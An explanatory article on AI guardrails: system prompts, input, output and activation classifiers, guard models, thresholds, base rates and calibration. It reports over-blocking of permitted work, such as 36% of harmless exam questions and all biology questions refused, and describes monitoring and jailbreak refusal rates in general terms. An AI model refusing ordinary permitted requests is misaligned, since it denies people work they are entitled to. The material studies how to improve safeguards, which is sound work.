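# Guardrail layers and policy classifiers: steering an AI assistant during a conversation, and how reliable it is

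## Where a conversation can be steered after the model is trained

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with other software around it. Training gives the model its general habits. The company that runs the assistant then adds written instructions, called the system prompt, which apply from the start of every conversation. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model's training and system prompt that checks or changes behaviour while the assistant is running. Guardrails check what the user sends, inspect the reply or the computation behind it, and sometimes stop or replace an answer.

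A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the whole text so far, x₁ to xₜ, to compute the probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) of every possible next token. This calculation also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. The software picks a next token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the reply grows in steps, other software can inspect or stop it between any two tokens.

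Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output. Developers first fit the weights to a vast body of text, then adjust them with sample answers and ratings so that the model tends to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. After release, the weights stay the same for every user until the developer ships a new version. The system prompt is much easier to change because it is only text that the operator places before the user's first message. It might name the assistant or limit a shop's chatbot to questions about orders.

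### Why a system prompt is a weak control

The model receives the system prompt as tokens in the same sequence as everything the user types. Markers show where each part begins, and model developers train the model to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in the mechanism enforces this learned tendency. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" in which the platform's rules outrank the application developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Their review of 287 papers found mixed results. In some studies, an explicit statement of values made unsafe answers less common. In others, models lost track of instructions in long or contradictory contexts, or followed lower-ranking instructions more reliably than higher-ranking ones. They warn of a "false sense of control" among regulators who treat a prompt's wording as a proxy for the model's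 behaviour.

Conflict between instructions is one source of failure. In *IHEval*'s tests (2025), models followed the system message less well as more of the other input contradicted it. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got models to handle such conflicts considerably better by training them on realistic examples, but judged that current techniques still fell short. Both studies date from February 2025, several model generations ago, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how today's assistants perform.

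Distance from an instruction also affects how reliably a model follows it, though the newer evidence concerns rules introduced during a conversation. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 240 conversations and measured the share of rules then in force that each reply obeyed. That share fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) records a similar failure in GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, which was told never to recommend a product above $50 and recommended $349 headphones eight turns later. Numerical limits embedded in a longer rule accounted for 63% of failures on logical rules in that study, and the pattern appeared in five of the seven models.

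### One message through the stack

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into a phone if I don't know the passcode?" The phone may belong to the user, a dead parent or a partner.

The first check is on the input. A classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, scores how likely the user's message is to break the rules. *NeuroFilter* (2026) notes that checking at this stage can stop an attack before the assistant uses any computing power on a reply. The classifier works from the message and, in some designs, the earlier turns, but it can't assess a reply that hasn't been written. With the phone question, nearly everything depends on that reply, since advice to visit the manufacturer with proof of purchase harms nobody.

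If the message passes, the model uses its trained judgement to decide how to respond, based on the system prompt and the conversation. It may refuse, ask whose phone it is, or describe only the official recovery procedure. But the user talks to it directly and it cannot check what they say, so an invented story about a late father can influence its decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks (inputs built to get around safeguards), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, about one such request in twelve is left for the other layers to catch.

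A small classifier can also monitor the model's activations during generation. OpenAI added such classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in internal training and evaluation runs, they operate at every sampled token and pass doubtful cases to more compute-intensive automated investigators. It puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Such a classifier can flag a forbidden sentence before it is finished. However, it cannot determine who owns the phone, and it needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet does not have. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four large vendors as of May 2026 and found none that offered activation monitoring to customers.

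An output classifier checks the reply itself, so it can distinguish official recovery steps from a guide to defeating the lock. But most assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the classifier must judge incomplete text whose meaning may change by the last line, and the operator can't retract what the user has already read. The operator can hold the text until the check is done, which delays the reply, or check only doubtful cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, describes a system that blocks a prompt with a high score immediately and reviews the reply only when the prompt's score falls in a middle range.

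A score takes effect only when a rule turns it into an intervention. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a blocked reply as the usual result in ChatGPT, and a ban for egregious conduct. Other systems pass the request to a different model. With Astra, a separate monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, while a task sent through the API stops. Because the rule acts on the score alone, it treats false alarms the same as true ones, and OpenAI warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

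The last stage comes hours or days later, too late to change the reply, when automated systems and people go through logs and accounts. A reviewer may learn that the person with the phone question had asked the day before how to follow someone's location unnoticed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that signs of violence can also look harmless in one message but not in the pattern across conversations. The company's trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and can ban the user, who may appeal, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90, but some OpenAI customers have arrangements that exclude their content from the logs or prevent its retention altogether, which leaves reviewers little or nothing to read.

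### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these stages rest on a classifier, and a classifier can err by missing a harmful message or by flagging a harmless one. What counts as harmful depends on the policy, the written rules that say which content or conduct a guardrail must catch and which it must let through. The classifier gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an intervention. Take 100 messages, of which 10 truly violate the policy, and a threshold of 0.5:

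| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Four measures describe this result:

- **Recall** is the share of violating messages that the classifier catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that truly violate the policy: 8 of 17, or 47%.
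- **Base rate** is the share of all messages that truly violate the policy: 10 of 100, or 10%.

A higher threshold flags fewer messages, both violating and harmless. At 0.8, the same classifier might catch 5 violating messages and flag one harmless one, which lowers recall to 50% and raises precision to 83%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate even when the classifier stays the same.

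*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested an input check on 720 prompts labelled harmful, from the test sets AdvBench and XSTest, and 250 safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Without a guardrail, the assistant answered 527 of the harmful prompts (73.2%). With the input check at a threshold of 0.50, it answered 17 (2.4%), but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27. The check itself blocked 698 harmful prompts, a recall of 96.9%, and 24 safe ones, a false positive rate of 9.6%.

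Its precision works out at 96.7%, but that figure would give anyone running a live service too favorable an impression, because 74% of the test prompts were harmful, a much higher share than an ordinary assistant receives. The false positive rate, by contrast, is probably higher than it would be with everyday messages, because the safe prompts were deliberately chosen to be tricky.

### What counts as a guardrail

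*Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes alignment, which changes a model's parameters during training, from guardrails, which work from outside the model while it is in use. An operator can update or replace guardrails without retraining the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

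Access controls, such as identity checks, usage quotas and account bans, determine who may use the system and how much. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes access safeguards, which keep malicious people out, from system safeguards, which stop the system from behaving harmfully for someone who already has access. System safeguards are a broader category than guardrails because they can also include refusals trained into the model.

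That refusal is the first hard case, because a refusal from the model and a blocked message from a classifier can look identical to a user. By the definition above, the model's refusal is not a guardrail, because it comes from training. The distinction matters because an operator can move a classifier's threshold in minutes, whereas changing the model's own refusals takes more training. Ansari adds that fine-tuning (further training by someone who has a copy of the model or is allowed to adapt it) removes protections inside the model, while controls on the provider's platform can survive it. Some systems combine the two. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. The refusal comes from the model, but a guardrail makes it stricter based on information about the account.

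An instruction inserted mid-conversation is harder to classify. The test materials for *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* include a message labeled "system reminder", which restates a rule with an instruction to apply it to every later response. Software that detects a lapse and inserts such a message is a guardrail, since it acts during the conversation and from outside the model. But the message itself is only text, so it can't force the model to comply. *IHEval* notes that training usually teaches models to follow the most recent instruction, so the message's late position may help, but the user's next message will be more recent.

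The software also can't rely on the model to keep track of the rules. *StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B write out the rules in force before each answer. The model's lists matched the true ones 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less well. The paper concluded that a separate program has to keep the list.

### From word lists to language-model guards

The oldest filters compare text with a list of forbidden words or patterns. Websites used them long before chatbots, and later added small statistical classifiers. Both kinds of filter are fast and easy to understand, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, they miss context, handle paraphrase poorly and fail against new attacks. Moderation interfaces then offered filtering as a service. A developer sends in text and receives a score for each of several categories, such as hate or violence. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched one such interface,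 Perspective, in 2017, and OpenAI opened its own to developers in 2022.

In 2023 developers began using language models as guardrails for other language models. According to *guardscope* (2026), Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets developers specify checks on input, output and execution in a dedicated language. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that does the screening itself. Older tools are still in use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material, alongside classifiers and reasoning models.

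Guardrails differ by provider. Ansari found that Amazon sells a configurable filter layer, Google lets developers set a threshold for each of four categories of harm, OpenAI offers a free moderation interface that developers call themselves, and Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, notifying customers of a refusal only through a signal in the response.

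## How a written policy becomes a classifier's decision

A policy needs two parts before a classifier can apply it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a taxonomy, which lists the categories of harm, from guidelines, which define what is and isn't allowed within each category. The guidelines can be stricter than a category's name suggests. Llama Guard's category for suicide and self-harm covers encouragement and instructions, but when a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, it also covers any reply without links to health resources, even a supportive one. Policies also need exceptions. Google's policy in *ShieldGemma* (2024) prohibits sexually explicit content but permits medical terms and sex education.

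Developers can turn a written policy into a score in three ways. They can train a classifier on examples labelled under the policy, give the policy to a language model each time it classifies something, or use the policy to generate the training examples.

### Training on a fixed list of categories

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as allowed or not under a policy. Inan and colleagues built it from Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion weights. They took opening messages from a dataset that Anthropic had collected and had a Meta model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to attack the company's own systems, then marked each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it one of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content,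 illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The 13,997 labelled pairs were unevenly spread, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Llama Guard receives the categories and their descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the category's code. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under the criminal planning category. The probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" serves as the score, and the operator can set a threshold on it.

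ShieldGemma calculates its score in a similar way, but takes one policy at a time and asks whether the text violates it. The model gives a probability to each of the two possible answers, and in the standard setting the score is:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Because each policy has its own score, an operator can be strict about harassment and lenient about profanity.

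Other developers changed what the guard reports. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 13 categories and added a separate judgement of whether the assistant refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so an operator can't use a harm label to find needless refusals. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) also covers hallucination, meaning answers that aren't supported by the documents the assistant retrieved. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard, which has nine categories, was trained on more than 1.19 million samples and has a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies differ.

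Some of these model families have been updated more recently than others. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open models, including a version of Llama Guard with 12 billion weights and 14 categories. For WildGuard and ShieldGemma, it used the 2024 models. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it doesn't replace the text guard. IBM's current version is Granite Guardian 4.1, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, and IBM now lets users add their own criteria to the built-in ones.

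### Giving the classifier the policy to read

A classifier trained only on labeled examples "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as an alternative, in two sizes of about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. It takes a policy and a message, reply or whole chat, and gives a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The policy can cover almost anything. OpenAI's examples include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site.

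OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgements, so the tool learned to apply a policy rather than memorise one. The developer puts the policy in the system prompt and the content to be classified in the user message. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, sets up gpt-oss-safeguard this way. It also tests DynaGuard, a smaller guard that receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript and answers PASS or FAIL.

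The wording of the policy now affects every decision directly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and safe content, and short examples of each. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" and suggests that the policy call for human review of ambiguous cases. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but in early tests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, worked best. That length leaves little room for exceptions. The guide also reports small but meaningful losses in accuracy when one prompt contains several policies.

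OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on prompts that contain several policies. An item counts as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner got 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a much larger general model, got 43.2%. A model's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than its score on this test. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right on only 44% of items. Still, an operator who needs every label to be right can't rely on either gpt-oss-safeguard model, because both got at least one label wrong on more than half the items.

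Results on single, simpler tasks were much better. Both sizes had F1 scores of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, and 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a public set of real user messages to a chatbot. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. For biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Sometimes the reasoning runs alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait, and the system intervenes if it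 finds a violation.

The written reasoning is useful to a reviewer, but it doesn't prove that the model applied the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A reviewer still has to check any rule cited for a verdict against the content.

### Using a constitution to write the training examples

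Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, keep the fast trained classifier but replace most of the hand-labelled data. They work at Anthropic and developed the method to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their policy is a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry. The method then goes as follows:

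1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to avoid harm and so rarely refuses, writes queries that span the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
3. Another language model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, all without changing their meaning.
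5. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including some that run over several turns.
6. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text, which contractors supplied, and fine-tune language models on the whole collection to serve as classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals. Without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier could do well in training by flagging any mention of a chemical. Similarly, the Qwen team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its model doesn't learn to flag the word "make".

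Synthetic data still needs correct labels, and developers differ on where those should come from. Sharma and colleagues ask a language model for a harmful or a harmless reply and use the request as the label. Google also generated most of ShieldGemma's data with a language model, but didn't assume the output would match the request. When it asked for hate speech about chefs, the model produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Three human raters decided whether such examples violated the policy. The constitution method doesn't need human raters, but the classifier then depends on how well the generating model understands the categories and learns its mistakes.

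### What happens when the policy changes

Suppose a study app for teenagers blocks every mention of dangerous viral challenges. Its operator then decides to let students ask why a challenge is dangerous, but not how to do it.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator can edit the policy and the new rule applies to the next message. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies that operators can use. One of them allows the question "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?" but prohibits encouragement to try the challenge. A badly worded rule takes effect just as quickly as a good one. OpenAI recommends testing a new policy on sample content first to find definitions that are too broad.

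The operator of a fixed-category guard can try changing a category's description. Llama Guard allows this to some extent. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would classify only by the categories it was given. They then tested the model on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which follows a different policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds; a perfect score is 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also contained a few examples for each category. OpenAI's own classifier, built for that policy, scored 0.856.

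So prompting can move a fixed-category guard some way towards a new policy, at least when the two policies overlap as much as these did. For a larger change, the operator needs new labels and more training, but can start from the existing guard. After fine-tuning on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it.

The constitution method falls between the two. The operator changes only a few sentences, but the classifier doesn't take them as input, so the developer has to generate new examples and retrain it. In return, the finished classifier doesn't need to reason through a policy for every message. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) suggests another compromise, a guard trained to work with or without written reasoning. On custom policies, reasoning guards outperformed non-reasoning ones by 3–4%, so an operator could turn reasoning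 on when the categories change and leave it off otherwise.

### When two annotators disagree

All three methods need someone to decide what the right label is, and careful people often differ. For WildGuard's test set, three annotators independently judged each of 1,725 prompts with their replies. Rao and colleagues report the agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

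A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators reached 0.72 on whether the assistant had refused, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was harmful. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.50 means they agreed on whether a reply was harmful 75% of the time.

The usual way to settle disagreements between annotators is a majority vote, which both WildGuard and ShieldGemma use. But a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote, so the classifier is trained to be equally confident in both. Rao and colleagues also removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which was possible because annotators could answer "unsure". Their test set therefore lacks some of the hardest cases, which a live service still has to classify.

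The Qwen team tried to preserve the disagreement. It had found that the mix of training examples affects a guard's strictness. With twice as many safe examples, the model began to let through borderline content that it had previously classified as unsafe. The team split its training data into two halves and, on each half, trained a lenient model and a strict model by varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on. Where the two models disagreed, the team applied the label "controversial". An operator can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

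An operator can count the Qwen guard's "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the 79,331 prompts that Harsh and colleagues used, switching from loose to strict mode raised recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and lowered precision from 89.12% to 68.79%. In the Qwen team's own tests of its largest guard, strict mode had the higher F1 score on the Aegis dataset, 91.4 against 76.0, while loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat, 82.8 against 68.9. Much of that reversal probably comes from the datasets, whose annotators worked under different policies.

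The label records disagreement between two models, which may agree on a case that would divide human reviewers. A guard that reads the policy doesn't remove this problem either. If two people read a sentence of the policy differently, the model will apply one reading, and only a clearer sentence or a human decision can settle which was meant.

### Four classes of cybersecurity request

Some requests remain hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the policy. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories behind the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1:

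| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
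| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

"Dual use" means that the same capability serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic says this is true of all security work to some degree, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. The company sorts requests by how much more an attacker gains than a defender, so a request's class depends on its estimated harms and benefits as well as its subject.

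A security tester with a signed contract might send the message "I have an ordinary user account on this server. Get me administrator rights." An intruder with a stolen password might send it too. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases by who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but the message contains neither fact. Even if the user claims to have a contract, the claim could come from an intruder.

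More training can't solve this, because a classifier that sees only the text must give identical messages the same score. If 95 of every 100 people who send this message are authorised, blocking it fails 95 legitimate users and allowing it helps 5 intruders. Anthropic chose to block it and says it will continue to until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. Identifying them requires information from outside the message, such as a check on the account.

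The text can be ambiguous about the task as well as the person. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse-engineering it (working out how it functions) is benign. Someone who pastes in malware and asks why one function fails could be a defender trying to understand the code or its author trying to repair it.

Anthropic classes vulnerability finding, the search for weaknesses in software, as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the weakness, and as low-risk if they could. A developer who asks Fable to check some code usually doesn't know which kind of weakness it contains. The same request may also move from high-risk to low-risk within a year, as other models become able to find a weakness that only Fable can find today, so someone has to keep revising the labelled examples.

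### Redrawing the boundary in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company feared it could help someone develop a biological weapon. When the biology classifier fired, the system sent the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing it. As a result, people with everyday health questions often lost access to the model they had chosen.

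Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company changed this. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out the benign uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised text and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help users interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks.

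Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's post uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why safe and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the drug by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison.

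An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which a classifier flags a request, or by retraining the classifier on better examples. Retraining can do this without letting more harmful requests through. Suppose a classifier gives a question about a blood test a score of 0.70 and a request to make a virus more infectious a score of 0.65. A threshold of 0.60 flags both. Raising the threshold to 0.68 lets the virus request through and still flags the blood test question. No threshold can block the virus request and allow the blood test question, because the blood test question has the higher score. Retraining can correct the order, for example by giving the blood test question 0.10 and the virus request 0.80. Any threshold between those two scores then flags only the virus request.

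Anthropic describes its update as the first kind of improvement, in which the classifier got better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. The new constitution and the retraining fit that account, but the 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't establish it, because a looser threshold could have produced the same fall. Better evidence would be the classifier's recall on the same set of harmful requests before and after the update. Anthropic doesn't report this in its post and says only that the classifier still generally fires. It also acknowledges that it moved the boundary to let through many benign requests it had previously blocked as a precaution, so some of the reduction may reflect a decision to accept a smaller safety margin.

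Professional biologists can send the same requests that a weapons developer would, so a better constitution would not be enough to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

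## Thresholds, rare harms and the deliberate blocking of harmless requests

If the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, as they did for the virus request and the blood test question, the classifier will miss some harmful messages, flag some harmless ones, or both, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

A better score reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) build a guard model around the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is among harmful messages with how probable it is among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true ratio gives the highest possible recall for any given false positive rate. But even with the true ratio, a security tester and an intruder who send the same message get the same score.

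The operator therefore has to weigh one error against the other. Let q be the probability that a message is harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful message through and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

q × L > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (c + L)

If L is 99 times c, the operator should block any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Just above that threshold, nearly 99 of every 100 blocked messages are harmless, and the operator blocks them deliberately. The rule depends on the actual probability of harm, which a classifier's score often estimates poorly.

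### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

Most people who talk to an assistant want nothing dangerous, so the base rate is low, and this limits what a flag can tell the operator. Precision depends on the base rate as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A classifier with a recall of 95% catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Precision is 95 / 1,095, or about 9%, so ten of every eleven flags are false. The table keeps recall at 95% and changes only the false positive rate:

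| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of only 9%. In practice, an operator who raises the threshold to move down the table also loses some recall.

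The input check in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* had a precision of 96.7% on test prompts that were mostly harmful. If only one message in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.1%. Everyday messages would probably trigger fewer false flags than the test's tricky safe prompts, but 250 such prompts are too few to establish the low false positive rates a large service needs. Even if none of the 250 were flagged, the true rate could plausibly be above 1%.

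Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on what the operator does with a flag. If each flag led to a ban, the operator would ban about ten harmless users for every harmful one. As a first filter, the classifier is very useful, because reviewers examine about 1,100 exchanges instead of a million and still see 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

The same arithmetic applies to email security. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts review about 500 legitimate emails a day. If the true rate is 1.5%, they review about 750. A test with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails could easily miss that difference.

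### How false flags add up over a conversation

A classifier can make a mistake on every message a user sends. If each harmless message has a probability f of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 checks is about 9.5%. For a coding agent whose work passes through 1,000 checks, the chance is about 63%.

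In practice, a classifier's errors aren't independent, because the messages in a conversation share a subject and a writer, and the classifier may reread the same earlier turns each time. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June 2026, put 120 harmless exam questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each in a separate session. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%, including all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 15 on high-school mathematics. If each question had independently had a 36% chance of being blocked, the chance of all 15 biology questions being blocked would have been about one in five million.

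When false positives are clustered, they affect fewer users but affect each of them more severely. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags every message in one conversation out of 1,000 and nothing in the other 999. Its false positive rate per message is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of 100-message conversations contain a false flag, instead of the 9.5% expected if errors were independent. The users in the flagged conversations can't use the service at all. Operators can't distinguish clustered from independent errors using only the average rate, so they also have to measure the rate by subject and by user.

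### Can the operator treat a score as a probability?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. Formally, with ŷ for the predicted label, y for the true label and p̂ for the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Researchers can't check this for every possible value, so they sort predictions into M bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

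ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of predictions and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. Suppose a guard model makes 150 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 120 right, an accuracy of 80%. It makes another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, an accuracy of 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 0%, or about 11%.

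Liu, Huang and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025). The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). They note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the harmful prompts of HarmBench, another test set.

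The models tended to be overconfident. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard all made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. When scores cluster this close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few decisions.

Some of the confidence came from superficial cues. Llama Guard put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% when the prompt was a single blank space, and at 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe". Lek and colleagues found something similar when they showed newer guards prompts a piece at a time. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 100% when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt was harmless.

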